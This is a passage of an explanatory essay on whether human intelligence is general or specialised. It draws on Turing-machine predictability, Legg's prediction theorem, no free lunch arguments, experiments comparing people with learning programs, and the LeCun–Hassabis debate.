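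Their pessimism comes partly from a machine called Antihydra. It starts with 8. If the number is even, the machine multiplies it by 3/2. If it is odd, the machine multiplies it by 3, subtracts 1 and halves the result. This gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. Antihydra halts if, at any point, it has produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, as they seem to, it will almost certainly never halt. A probabilistic estimate puts the chance below 1 in 10^224,000,000. But nobody can prove that it never halts, and the problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, which concerns a similar rule and has been unsolved for decades.

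Whether people can predict Antihydra's behaviour depends on whether a prediction requires a proof. No one has yet proved whether it halts, but a person who understands the estimate can justifiably be more confident that it never halts than they can be of almost anything else. Even an unproved prediction is uncertain for some other six-state machines, one of which has an estimated 3 in 5 chance of running forever.

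Running the machines to see whether they halt doesn't help much more. The longest-running six-state machine currently known to halt takes more steps than a tower of powers of two (2^2^2^...) whose height is itself the value of a tower of 65,536 twos. A person could therefore watch a halting machine for the age of the universe without learning whether it would halt.

Predicting some machines with more states would mean settling famous mathematical questions. A 25-state machine can search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, so anyone who could predict all 25-state machines would know whether the conjecture is true. A 748-state machine can search for a contradiction in ZF, the standard axioms of set theory. If those axioms are consistent, they can't be used to prove that this machine runs forever. But people designed both machines to run these searches, so they don't show that a random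 748-state machine would be hard to predict.

### Guessing the rule from the output

Predictors that see only the output face a limit similar to Turing's. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg considered programs that read the first symbols of a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next one. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg allowed predictors unlimited time, memory and data.

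Even so, for every predictor there is a computable sequence that it gets wrong at every step. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor and writing the opposite of each guess. Take a predictor that guesses whichever symbol has been more common so far, and guesses 1 when there is a tie. It first guesses 1, so the sequence begins with 0. Now 0 is more common, so it guesses 0 and the next symbol is 1. That makes a tie again, so the sequence continues 0, 1, 0, 1 forever. Random guessing doesn't solve the problem, because the sequence can always continue with the symbol that the predictor is less likely to guess.

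The program that generates the hostile sequence consists of the predictor plus a short instruction to reverse its guesses, so the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity is at most slightly higher than the predictor's. From this, Legg derived his main theorem, that a predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits must have a complexity of about n bits or more. He also showed that about n bits are enough. Such a predictor runs all programs of up to n bits and makes its predictions from one whose output matches the symbols seen so far. The only built-in information that adds much to its complexity is the number of those programs that go on producing output forever.

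The theorem applies to humans if a person's guesses are computable, but it doesn't put a low limit on how well they can predict. A simple predictor can't be powerful, but a human brain is not simple, and a full description of one would presumably take an enormous number of bits. Complexity alone doesn't make a predictor good, and a simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 can learn a sequence of a million random digits followed by only 0s.

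Legg also found that the sequences that require a complex predictor are all extremely slow to compute. One short, fixed predictor can learn every sequence for which some program reaches the nth symbol in fewer than 2^n steps for all n beyond some point. This includes practically anything that a real computer could print at length. But the predictor is useless in practice, because after seeing 100 symbols it would run every program of up to 100 bits for 2^101 steps each, or more than 10^60 steps for a single guess. For the sequences that people are likely to see in a test, the obstacle is therefore the time it takes to find the rule.

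### No free lunch, and the reply from simplicity

The no free lunch theorems show that when every possible problem counts equally, no learning method does better on average than any other, or better than chance. For example, suppose three boxes each contain a 0 or a 1, and someone opens two and finds a 1 in each. If all eight ways of filling the boxes are equally likely, the third box is as likely to contain a 0 as a 1, and every guessing strategy is right half the time.

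Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, reply that it is a mistake to use equal weights, because what one has seen is then no evidence about anything else. With equal weights, a green sky tomorrow would be exactly as likely as a blue one, even after a thousand years of blue skies. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption absurd for any real situation.

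If simpler problems get more weight instead, as they do in universal intelligence, some methods beat chance. Lattimore and Hutter prove this with a learner that guesses 1 for the remaining cases whenever all the cases so far have been 1. The rule "always 1" is so simple that it keeps a fixed share of the weight however large the problem gets, while the share of each of the few alternatives still possible shrinks towards zero. They call this result "extremely weak" because it guarantees only some advantage over chance, which may be tiny.

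A more ambitious method is to pick the simplest rule that fits the data. Lattimore and Hutter show that this works well on structured problems if the data are well chosen, but nobody can compute it exactly. In their example, the sixteen four-digit binary strings from 0000 to 1111 are each labelled with their first digit. A learner that sees only the first eight labels, all 0, will probably conclude that every label is 0 and get the other eight wrong. If it sees a random selection of labels instead, it will probably find the right rule.

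*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) illustrates both sides of the argument with the 2^128 functions that turn seven binary inputs into one binary output. A neural network and a learner restricted to simple rules both beat chance when the target function is simple. But averaged over all the functions, every learner is right half the time, because almost none of the functions have a pattern to find.

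In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, Armstrong called the no free lunch theorems uninteresting, because nobody needs an intelligence that performs well in all environments when performing well in most is enough. A commenter, citing Hutter, answered the theorems by weighting environments by simplicity. Another participant replied that the full weighting is uncomputable, so a real AI would have to approximate it, and the approximation would do very badly in some rare worlds.

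Legg's theorem limits how rare those worlds can be. The sequence that defeats a predictor of K bits is at most slightly more complex than the predictor, so its weight can't be much less than 2^(−K). For the predictor that guesses the more common symbol, that sequence is one of the simplest and has a large weight. For something as complex as a person, the sequence built in this way could have a weight too small to matter. People may still fail on many simpler sequences, but the proof gives no reason to think they do.

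### The reply to Armstrong

Wei Dai objected that nothing with limited computing power can predict the behaviour of random Turing machines. This is true if "predict" means being right about all of them, which Turing's proof shows is impossible even for a program with unlimited time. But the typical machine can be predicted in the cases people have worked out. Most large random machines on a one-way tape fall off the end of it, and most of the five-state machines in the enumeration either halt early or loop.

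Armstrong answered that evolution had not produced a satisfactory general intelligence "in the AIXI form", but he didn't address computing power. AIXI is uncomputable, so nothing evolution could have produced would meet that standard. To show something about humans in particular, he would have to compare them with other predictors that have similar resources.

An unaided person could well do worse in such a comparison. At one step per second, it would take about a year and a half to run the five-state champion until it halts, and one mistake could make the result wrong. A laptop can check the whole proof, covering all 181 million machines, in about 45 minutes. But the person's weakness here is in bookkeeping, and it would show most clearly on the ordinary machines that a short program can settle. The collaboration's automated methods failed on Skelet #17, which is much closer to the "complicated"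 machines Armstrong had in mind, and people found the proof.

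## How people have performed on computer-generated tasks

The people who settled the hardest five-state machines had computers, colleagues and no deadline, but Armstrong's doubt is about someone who has to work out an unfamiliar rule alone, probably within minutes. Since the late 1990s, a small group of researchers, mostly in Valencia and Melbourne, have designed tests based on program length and given two of them to people. Other experimenters have used video games, which are much less random but show how heavily people rely on what they already know.

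### Letter series graded by program length

José Hernández-Orallo and N. Minaya-Collado published the C-test in 1998. Each item gives the start of a series of letters and a space for the next one, as in an IQ test. Psychologists usually measure an item's difficulty by counting how many people get it right, but in the C-test a computer calculates it before anyone has tried the item.

The calculation uses Leonid Levin's version of Kolmogorov complexity, which also counts running time. A program's score is its length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps it takes. A 10-bit program that runs for 16 steps therefore scores 10 + 4 = 14, and so does a 12-bit program that runs for 4 steps. The difficulty of a series is the lowest score of any program that prints it. Unlike ordinary Kolmogorov complexity, this is computable, because the search can abandon a program once its running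 time pushes its score above that of a program that works.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, give three sample items:

| Difficulty | Series | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | a, d, g, j | m |
| 12 | a, a, z, c, y, e, x | g |
| 14 | c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d | d |

The easiest series moves three letters forward each time. The next alternates between two series, one going backwards (a, z, y, x) and the other skipping every second letter (a, c, e, g). From the third letter on, the hardest repeats a block of four letters with each letter moved forward by one, from b, d, b, c to c, e, c, d, so the next block starts with d. This rule doesn't explain the opening c and a.

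The designers also wanted each series to have one clearly best answer. The series a, b, d would make a poor item, because the gaps could grow by one each time, which gives g, or double, which gives h, and neither rule is much simpler than the other. So they kept only series whose simplest rule fitted every letter and where no other rule was about as simple. This also reduces the influence of the reference machine, since a small change in program lengths is less likely to make a different rule the simplest.

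A person's C-test score is the share of correct answers at each difficulty, added up over all the difficulties. *C-tests revisited* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) allows an optional extra weight for harder items, so they always count at least as much as easier ones. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence gives harder tasks far less weight. A 14-bit task would have 1/128 of the weight of a 7-bit task, so a person who couldn't solve items beyond the middle of the C-test's difficulty range would lose much more on the C-test than on universal intelligence.

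People who did well on the test also tended to do well on ordinary IQ tests. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, call the correlation strong, but they also call the experimental procedure amateur and point out that many other difficult tasks correlate with IQ. People also did worse as the calculated difficulty rose. This result is more interesting for Armstrong's question, because nobody had used human performance to set the difficulties. Program length and running time apparently reflect some of what people find hard, at least in letter series.

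It is less clear how far up the scale people got. Hernández-Orallo remarks that the success rate seems to be very low from difficulty 8 upwards. That is hard to reconcile with the sample item at difficulty 9, which most adults who know the alphabet could probably solve.

A computer program then undermined the C-test as a measure of general intelligence. In 2003, Sanghi and Dowe wrote a program of about 960 lines of Perl, plus a list of 25,143 words, that scored above the human average of 100 on some IQ tests. It was an undergraduate project that took about a quarter of a semester's work. For number series, the program checks a short list of patterns, such as adding or multiplying by a fixed amount, squares, cubes, and Fibonacci-style sums. For question formats it couldn't handle, Sanghi and Dowe gave it the score expected from guessing.

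Dowe and Hernández-Orallo report that this program can also do slightly better than people on the C-test, and that it solved some high-difficulty items. The program evidently needs only a list of common patterns to do this, and it can't work out a kind of rule that isn't on the list. People who have seen many IQ tests may rely on a similar list, so a good human score on the C-test would not be strong evidence of generality either.

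### People and a learning program in the same environments

The C-test involves only prediction. *Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) used a task much closer to universal intelligence, in which people had to act and learn from rewards. It tested 20 people and Q-learning, which performed middlingly in the AIQ tests, in the same randomly generated environments. Legg and Veness mentioned this comparison.

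Each environment is a small set of cells joined by one-way arrows. A generator randomly chooses where each action leads from each cell, so "action 2" might lead from cell 1 to cell 4 and from cell 4 back to itself. There is always an action for staying put. The player shares the cells with two characters, Good and Evil, but isn't told which is which. The player gets a positive reward for sharing a cell with Good and a negative one for sharing a cell with Evil.

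Good and Evil repeatedly follow the same random list of actions, starting from different cells. Because the two are mirror images, a player who moves at random can expect an average reward of zero. The rewards depend on what the player does in every position, so one bad move can't ruin the rest of the game.

In a toy example, three cells form a ring, and on each turn everyone acts at once, either staying or moving one cell forward. Good starts on cell 1 and Evil on cell 2, and both follow the list "move, move, stay". The player also starts on cell 1 and always goes to the cell where Good was last seen.

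| Turn | Good and Evil | Good's cell | Evil's cell | Player's cell | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | move | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | move | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | stay | 3 | 1 | 3 | +1 |
| 4 | move | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | move | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | stay | 2 | 3 | 2 | +1 |

A player who chases Good earns an average of one third, while a player who has worked out the list can move in step with Good and earn 1 on every turn.

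The real test had seven environments, with 3 cells in the smallest and 9 in the largest. Good and Evil followed a list of actions that averaged one action per cell. Players got 20 turns in the smallest environment, 80 in the largest, and 350 across all seven. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues estimated about four seconds per turn, or a little over 20 minutes in total.

The people were PhD students, researchers and teachers from a university department, aged between 20 and 50. They saw the cells as coloured squares, the characters as neutral symbols and the rewards as arrows pointing up or down. Everything in the environment was visible. Each person played a different set of seven environments, which Q-learning also played.

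The people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning averaged 0.259, a difference well within what chance would produce (p = 0.506). With only 20 pairs, the experiment could not have detected a small difference. The range implied by the published test statistic runs from people scoring about 0.09 worse than the program to about 0.05 better, which rules out a large human advantage on these tasks.

Neither people nor Q-learning did significantly worse in the larger environments, perhaps because those also allowed more turns. Both did worse when the list of actions was more complex. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues measured complexity by the length of the list after ordinary file compression, a crude method for such short lists. The correlation between complexity and reward was −0.257 for people and −0.444 for Q-learning, so complexity accounted for about 7% of the variation in people's rewards and about 20%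 of the variation in Q-learning's.

One possible reason is that people carried experience over from one environment to the next, while Q-learning started from scratch each time. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suggest this but say they would need more data. People also differ from one another, which adds variation unrelated to complexity, whereas the program was identical in all 20 tests.

The scores look low compared with what is possible in similar environments. In *Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2011), Q-learning slowly rose to about 0.625 over 10,000 turns in an 8-cell environment. A fixed rule scored close to 0.5 by stepping onto Good's cell whenever it was adjacent and otherwise moving at random while trying to avoid Evil. An agent that could foresee Good's next move scored about 0.83. These figures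 can't be compared directly with the human average, because they come from a single environment with far more turns and the fixed rule had the advantage of knowing which character was Good. But they suggest that neither the people nor Q-learning had come close to mastering their environments in 80 turns or fewer.

### Whether the tie discredits the test or the people

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that the test was probably not general enough. They did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so a test on which it matched university researchers could not be measuring the real difference between the two. They added that the experiment could not settle this conclusively.

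This reasoning depends on a point Armstrong disputes. He thought people might score poorly on any measure that isn't modelled on them. If researchers reject measures because people score poorly on them, the measures they keep will all rank people highly, regardless of how general human intelligence really is. Someone who shared Armstrong's view in 2011 could have accepted the tie and concluded that people in unfamiliar surroundings learn about as well as a simple algorithm.

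The designers had other reasons for distrusting the test, some of which don't depend on assumptions about how people should score. Good and Evil, the only other characters, never reacted to the player. The original theory called for a Turing-complete language to control the characters, but the experiment used fixed lists of actions instead, so no environment could contain anything more complex than a repeating pattern. Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues add in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* that the exercises were independent, so people couldn't build on what they had learned, which is supposed to be one of their strengths over simple learning algorithms. The environments also had no noise.

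They also suggest that the environments were small enough for Q-learning to keep a table of every situation. This explanation fits the smallest environments better than the largest. With 9 cells, there are 648 ways to arrange Good, Evil and the player, since Good and Evil never share a cell. The program had only 80 turns. Many of those arrangements never come up, because Good and Evil repeat themselves, but Q-learning would still have had to act in many situations it had seen once or not at all.

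Insa-Cabrera and colleagues also tuned the program before the 350-turn test. They chose its learning rate and planning horizon by trying 400 combinations, each in 1,000 random environments of 10,000 turns, for a total of 4 billion turns. The people had no practice, but they already knew that an upward arrow in a green circle probably means something good.

A longer or harder test might not have put people ahead of Q-learning. The participants found some of the most complex patterns very difficult, and Q-learning needs many turns to reach its best performance, so Insa-Cabrera and colleagues thought extra time could even widen the gap in its favour. They wanted different environments, with more weight on ones in which knowledge accumulates and other characters respond. People would probably do better in those, but the new set might not be a fairer sample of all computable environments, since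 the weighting would come from an idea of what intelligence is for rather than from program length.

People scored clearly above the zero that random play earns, but this is weak evidence on Armstrong's first prediction, because a repeating list of about nine actions is nothing like a random complicated machine. The result is more relevant to his second prediction, of a low score on the scale behind AIXI, because simple environments make up so much of that scale. People did about as well in these simple environments as a method from 1989.

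### Removing what people already know

The display in that experiment used neutral symbols because a skull and crossbones for Evil would have given the answer away. Most video games are full of such hints, so a newcomer can guess that a ladder is for climbing and that spikes are dangerous before pressing a key.

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people's prior knowledge, meaning what they know before seeing a task, helps them solve a video game. They made altered versions of a game, each hiding a different kind of visual information that lets players use this knowledge. Hiding some of this information increased the time people needed to solve the game from 2 minutes to over 20. The knowledge that mattered most was very general, such as the expectation that a scene contains distinct objects and that things that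 look alike behave alike.

Such changes would have little effect on a program that starts with no concept of an object. The game's Kolmogorov complexity presumably changes little too, since replacing one set of pictures with another hardly lengthens the game's code. So people can take at least ten times as long on one environment as on another with nearly the same weight in universal intelligence. How a person ranks against a program could then depend on which version of the game the tester happened to choose.

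It is sometimes easy to read too much into this result. Players who needed 20 minutes still worked out a game that looked like nothing they knew, and 20 minutes is not long. Even in the altered games, they knew that they were playing a game, that games have goals and that pressing keys makes something move. A random program in the AIQ test has none of these familiar features except a reward.

People do much better against programs when the tasks resemble the physical world. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022) compared 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 programs that developers had entered in a 2019 competition. The tasks took place in a three-dimensional arena with simulated physics, containing walls, ramps, pushable boxes and coloured balls that stand for food. The player has to reach a green ball. The player loses points over time, and touching a red ball or a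 red patch of floor ends the attempt.

The competition has 300 tasks at ten levels of difficulty, nearly all of them copied from experiments on animals. The researchers drew four tasks at random from each level and put these 40 online as a game. The developers had been able to train their programs in the arena with all the objects, but had not seen the tasks.

Children and programs did about equally well at basic navigation, but the children were significantly better at most of the other tasks. They did better when they had to detour around a barrier to reach food, work out where the food was by ruling out other places, or remember that it still existed after it went out of sight. Both did badly on tasks that required a tool.

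The programs' failures are weak evidence now, since they date from 2019. The contrast with the Good and Evil experiment is more useful. University researchers could not beat a simple learning algorithm among randomly connected cells, while six-year-olds beat much more elaborate programs in a world with walls and gravity. The two experiments differ in too many ways to prove that familiarity made the difference, but together with the altered video games they suggest that it did. This fits the idea that people would do better on a reference machine with physics built in.

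### Tasks chosen because people can solve them

A more basic difficulty with human scores is that they depend on how the tasks were selected. Suppose a designer generates 1,000 random programs, tries them on volunteers and keeps the 20 that most of the volunteers can solve. People will score close to 100% on the finished test, though they would have scored about 2% on the original 1,000 programs. Their score on the test would be just as high if those 20 were the only programs they could solve out of a million.

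Such a test can still be useful for measuring machines. If people can solve every task and a program can't, the program lacks something that people have. But the test can't reveal what people lack, because the designer has already removed the tasks that might have shown it.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo describe an extreme case, the CAPTCHA, which websites use to keep out automated visitors. Designers choose a problem that nearly all people can solve and current programs can't, such as reading distorted letters, and replace it once programs can solve it. Choosing problems this way guarantees a gap between people and machines. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo thought a set of IQ questions picked to defeat machines would have the same fault. Ordinary IQ tests have a milder form of it, since psychologists have spent over a century refining them to work well for people.

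The experiments in this section differ in how strongly their tasks favour people:

| Experiment | Where the tasks came from | What favoured people |
|---|---|---|
| C-test | Letter series graded by the cost of their programs | The designers kept to difficulties that they thought suited people |
| Insa-Cabrera and colleagues | Randomly connected cells and random lists of actions | Few cells, short lists and a clear display, but no selection by human success |
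| Dubey and colleagues | One video game and altered versions of it | People could solve the original in about 2 minutes |
| *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* | Laboratory tasks for animals | Animals had already solved tasks of these kinds |

For the C-test, the range was 7 to 14. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo say that series below 7 looked trivial and series above 14 were really challenging, meaning challenging to the designers. This range is sensible if the aim is to tell one person from another, because items that everybody passes or everybody fails don't help with that. But nobody can convert a person's C-test score into the share of all letter series that the person can solve, because almost all series lie above the range.

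Designers can also overestimate people. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* points out that earlier papers had called the competition's tasks easy for humans without testing any. It calls this mistake "anthropofabulation", a term from Buckner. Children don't reliably think of bending a wire into a hook until they are 8 to 10 years old, although the task seems trivial. In another experiment, adults sometimes steered food away from a trap on top of a tube, although they knew that food doesn't fall upwards. Because the researchers had not removed the tasks that children fail, the children's poor results with tools were more informative than their good results elsewhere.

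Among these four, only the experiment with Good and Evil used randomly generated tasks without selecting ones that people or animals could do. People did not clearly outperform the learning program in that experiment, whereas the children beat the programs on most of the tasks adapted from animal experiments. One experiment with 20 people is weak evidence for a general rule. Still, anyone who cites human success on a benchmark as evidence of human generality should first find out which tasks the designers discarded.

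Selecting tasks does less harm if the result is reported as a curve instead of a single percentage. Hernández-Orallo proposes plotting an agent's success at each level of difficulty, continuing until success falls to nearly zero. The height of the curve at the easy end then matters less than where it drops. A tester who starts at difficulty 7 misses the easier part of the curve but does not change the shape of the rest, if the tasks at each level are a fair sample of that level.

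Interactive tasks need a better definition of difficulty than the complexity of the environment. For example, Legg and Hutter describe a complex environment that always gives the maximum reward, so nobody can fail in it. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe an environment that behaves without any pattern for 1,000 turns and then repeats those turns forever. Its program must be long because it stores the first 1,000 turns, but the rule is only to repeat them.

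Hernández-Orallo therefore measures the complexity of the solution. The difficulty of an environment μ is the length of the shortest agent that does well enough in it:

h(μ) = min { L(π) : E[R(π, μ)] ≥ 1 − ε }

Here L(π) is the length of the agent's program in bits, E[R(π, μ)] is its expected score on a scale from 0 to 1, and ε is how far short of a perfect score it may fall. If ε is 0.1 and the shortest agent that averages at least 0.9 is 12 bits long, the difficulty is 12, however long the environment's program is.

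Every agent's curve therefore reaches zero at some difficulty. An agent of 80 bits can't succeed at a task of difficulty 81, because if it did, the task's difficulty would be 80 or less. For a person, as with Legg's theorem about prediction, this limit is too high to matter in practice, because people would run out of time and ideas long before they reached it. If difficulty also includes running time, as it does in the C-test, the curve is guaranteed to reach zero only if the tester limits how long agents may compute, since a very short program can solve some extremely difficult tasks by running for a huge number of steps.

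More recent tests have moved further from human material. *SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues) presents an open-ended test for frontier AI models that grows in complexity. It draws on the mathematics of randomness and optimal inference to avoid human-centred questions and expected answers. Such a test could avoid the selection problem, but it can score humans on the same scale only if they take it under the same conditions.

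None of the experiments described here gave people random programs from a universal machine and kept the ones those people couldn't understand. The Good and Evil experiment came closest, but its generator could produce only repeating lists. The experiments also didn't compare people with and without a computer, or a few minutes of thought with a few days, although the commenter who proposed the test in 2014 expected the answer to depend on both.

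## Whether human intelligence is general or specialised

Nobody knows how people would score on an unselected sample of random programs, so the argument over human generality has mostly relied on other evidence, such as chess, evolution, the wiring of the eye and the history of technology. In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that people only think they are general. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

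LeCun and three co-authors made the case at more length two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They begin by separating two reasons people give for calling humans general. The first is that an average educated adult can plan, move around, think abstractly and do many other things. The second is that humans as a group can specialise in anything, whether plumbing or advanced mathematics. They think both reasons are circular, because each defines generality by what humans do and then treats humans as the model of it.

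### Chess

LeCun's favourite example is chess. He said on the podcast that "we suck" at it because playing well means exploring a huge tree of possible moves, and people don't have enough memory for that. Goldfeder and colleagues question whether even Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the greatest player of all time, is good at chess. He seems good because people compare him with other people, but he clearly isn't good compared with the best computers, and writing a program that beats him is no longer particularly difficult.

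Hassabis answered that Carlsen has finite memory and limited time for each move. He found it more remarkable that people invented chess, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

Carlsen's results show how well a person can do at one task, while generality is about how many tasks a person can learn. Deep Blue was very good at chess but couldn't play draughts. Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that they mean learning many tasks to a high level, but then the standard depends on the best machine available. If someone released a better chess program, every human player would be worse by this standard, even though their ability hadn't changed.

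The chess example shows that human ability has a ceiling, even in a game people designed for themselves. Hassabis's point about inventing chess is weaker than it sounds, since people tend to invent games they can play. The 747 is better evidence of the range of human ability, but no single person could have built one.

### What evolution prepared people for

Neither side disputes that evolution shaped the brain for a life very different from the modern one. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that selection shaped people to survive in the physical world, and they cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that walking is easy for people and hard for computers, while chess is the reverse. A very complicated task can feel easy because it mattered to our ancestors. They conclude that people adapt extremely well, but only within the range of tasks they evolved to do.

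Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares start from the same history but reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour, and a sperm whale can dive miles below the sea's surface. People have flown faster and dived deeper in machines, although their ancient ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear. Nobody is born knowing how to build a moon rocket, so people must have managed it through a more widely useful ability to learn.

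Whether human intelligence is specialised depends largely on how one describes the range of tasks it evolved to handle. If people evolved to make spears and track animals, moon rockets are far outside that range, yet people have adapted to them. If people evolved to handle anything that yields to planning and abstract thought, rockets are inside the range, but it is then so wide that "specialised" means little. Goldfeder and colleagues list complex planning and abstract thinking among the average adult's abilities, so they seem to need something like the wider range. Their claim would be easier to test if they named in advance the tasks outside it. They mention echolocation, which many animals do better than people, but that depends on the senses as well as on intelligence.

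### Tasks that no human can learn

In *Human ≠ AGI*, Yampolskiy (2020) names tasks that he claims prove humans are not general intelligences. He defines an agent as general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn, so he needs only one task that some other agent can learn and no human can. His candidates include working out a password from the sound of typing and telling from a retinal image whether a person smokes. Narrow AI programs could already do both in 2020. Yampolskiy thinks people without computers can't do such things to any degree and are unlikely to be able to learn.

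The problem with the proof is that no program is general by Yampolskiy's definition. Every predictor has a hostile sequence of the kind Legg described, which it can't predict but which a second program containing the sequence's rule predicts perfectly. Elsewhere Yampolskiy limits the definition to what an agent can learn efficiently, but this doesn't help much, because generating the hostile sequence takes hardly more work than making the original predictor's guesses.

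Yampolskiy also asks how anyone could know what humans can't learn. He suggests estimating how fast an average person processes information and showing that 120 years would be too short to learn a task a computer learns in seconds. That would prove people are too slow, which matters in practice, but not that the task contains anything they couldn't understand.

The AI researcher François Chollet, whom Yampolskiy quotes at length, gives an example in which speed matters less. People are fairly good at finding a short route that visits every city on a map, but in experiments they are much worse at finding the longest one. They do worse than one of the simplest rules, which is to always go next to the farthest unvisited city. The change is tiny for a computer, which only has to look for the largest total distance instead of the smallest. A learner with no built-in preference for short routes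 would presumably find the two tasks about equally hard.

This is good evidence that people start with a strong bias, but weaker evidence of a limit on what they can learn. People have looked for short routes all their lives and have had almost no practice with long ones. Anyone could learn the farthest-city rule in a minute if somebody explained it. Chollet adds that people are effectively unable to handle spaces of four or more dimensions. People can't picture such spaces, but mathematicians reason about them with algebra.

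LeCun proposed a more drastic test in an earlier interview, the AI Podcast clip *Yann LeCun*. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. In LeCun's hypothetical, a surgeon cuts these fibres in an infant and inserts a device that reconnects them in a fixed random order. All the information still reaches the brain, but LeCun is certain that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. Neurons in the visual cortex connect mostly to their neighbours, and signals from neighbouring points in the world would now arrive far apart in the cortex.

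Suppose the eye sees a row of six points, the first three dark and the last three light, and sends 000111, a simple edge. If the device delivers the points in the order 4, 1, 6, 2, 5, 3, the brain receives 101010, a pattern of stripes. When the edge moves one point to the right, the eye sends 000011 and the brain receives 001010, which doesn't look like the same stripes shifted along.

A computer could probably undo the scrambling by looking for fibres that tend to carry the same signal, since neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness. If LeCun is right, the visual cortex can't learn something that a more general learner could. This is a better argument for specialisation than chess, because the child has years to learn and a solution can be found. But it is a thought experiment about one part of the brain. As an adult, the same person could read about the device, record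 the signals from the fibres and write a program to sort them.

### Counting the possible functions

LeCun also makes an arithmetic argument about vision. Suppose the visual system has to learn a yes-or-no rule (a Boolean function), such as whether a pattern is present. With 2 bits, there are four possible inputs (00, 01, 10 and 11). A rule gives a yes or a no for each, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible rules. With n bits, there are 2^n inputs and 2^(2^n) rules.

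| Bits of input | Possible inputs | Possible rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2^1024, a number with 309 digits |
| 1,000,000 | 2^1,000,000 | 2^(2^1,000,000) |

In the AI Podcast interview, LeCun said that the visual cortex can compute only a tiny fraction of the possible rules for a million fibres, and that people are therefore "ridiculously specialized". He gave the number of rules as 2^1,000,000, but that is the number of possible inputs. The number of rules is far larger, which strengthens his case. Goldfeder and colleagues extend his argument to the whole brain, which they think can represent an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions.

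The arithmetic supports less than it seems to, because a person can represent any of the 2^1024 rules for 10 bits by writing its 1,024 answers on a sheet of paper and looking them up. Some people could do this from memory. Yampolskiy mentions that people have memorised 100,000 digits of pi, which is more information than the complete table for any rule of 18 bits. The obstacle is the length of the table, which doubles with each extra bit, rather than the number of possible rules. A table for a million bits would have 2^1,000,000 entries, too many for any brain, library or data centre to store.

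The same limit applies to anything with a finite memory. A memory of B bits has 2^B possible states, so it can represent at most 2^B rules. Suppose a brain stores 10^15 bits and a computer stores a billion times as many. For inputs of 100 bits, a complete table has about 1.3 × 10^30 entries. The brain can then represent at most a share of 2^(10^15 − 1.3×10^30) of all the rules, and the computer at most a share of 2^(10^24 − 1.3×10^30). The two exponents differ by less than one part in a million. If this makes the brain ridiculously specialised, the computer is almost equally specialised.

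Most of these rules also have no pattern to find. Fewer than one in a million of the 10-bit rules have a description more than 20 bits shorter than the full table. Any learner has to memorise the answers to the rest almost one by one, so a person's failure to see a pattern in them isn't a blind spot.

The count also treats all rules as equally important, as the no free lunch theorems do. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Chollet points out that real tasks aren't a uniform sample of all possible problems, because the laws of physics make our universe a specialised environment. Yampolskiy also cites work by Max Tegmark and colleagues, who argue that neural networks do well partly because the laws of physics tend to produce exceptionally simple kinds of data. A brain that handles those kinds well could be useless on almost all functions and still manage most of the problems it meets.

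When physicists describe a gas, they track a few quantities, such as pressure and temperature, and ignore the position and momentum of each molecule. They call the energy in this ignored motion heat. LeCun thinks it very possible that the motion has a strong structure that people are not wired to perceive. If he is right, what people dismiss as noise may contain patterns that a different mind would find obvious.

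He gives no evidence of such a pattern in a gas, but the retina pictures may be a real case of the same kind. They contained information about smoking that people apparently hadn't noticed, and a program found it, although people wrote that program. A pattern that people miss, but whose description is short enough for another learner to find, is better evidence of human limits than the number of Boolean functions.

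### Running any program and finding the right one

Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it learns. The Decoder quotes him as arguing that, in theory, a general system "in the Turing Machine sense" can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He described both human brains and AI foundation models as approximate Turing machines.

A person with enough paper can follow any table of rules. Goldfeder and colleagues think it far from obvious that the brain alone is approximately Turing-complete, but they say that even if it is, this wouldn't change much, because real people have limited memory, time and attention. A person who can run any program may also still be unable to find the right one. There are 2^100 programs of exactly 100 bits, and trying a billion of them per second would take about 40 trillion years.

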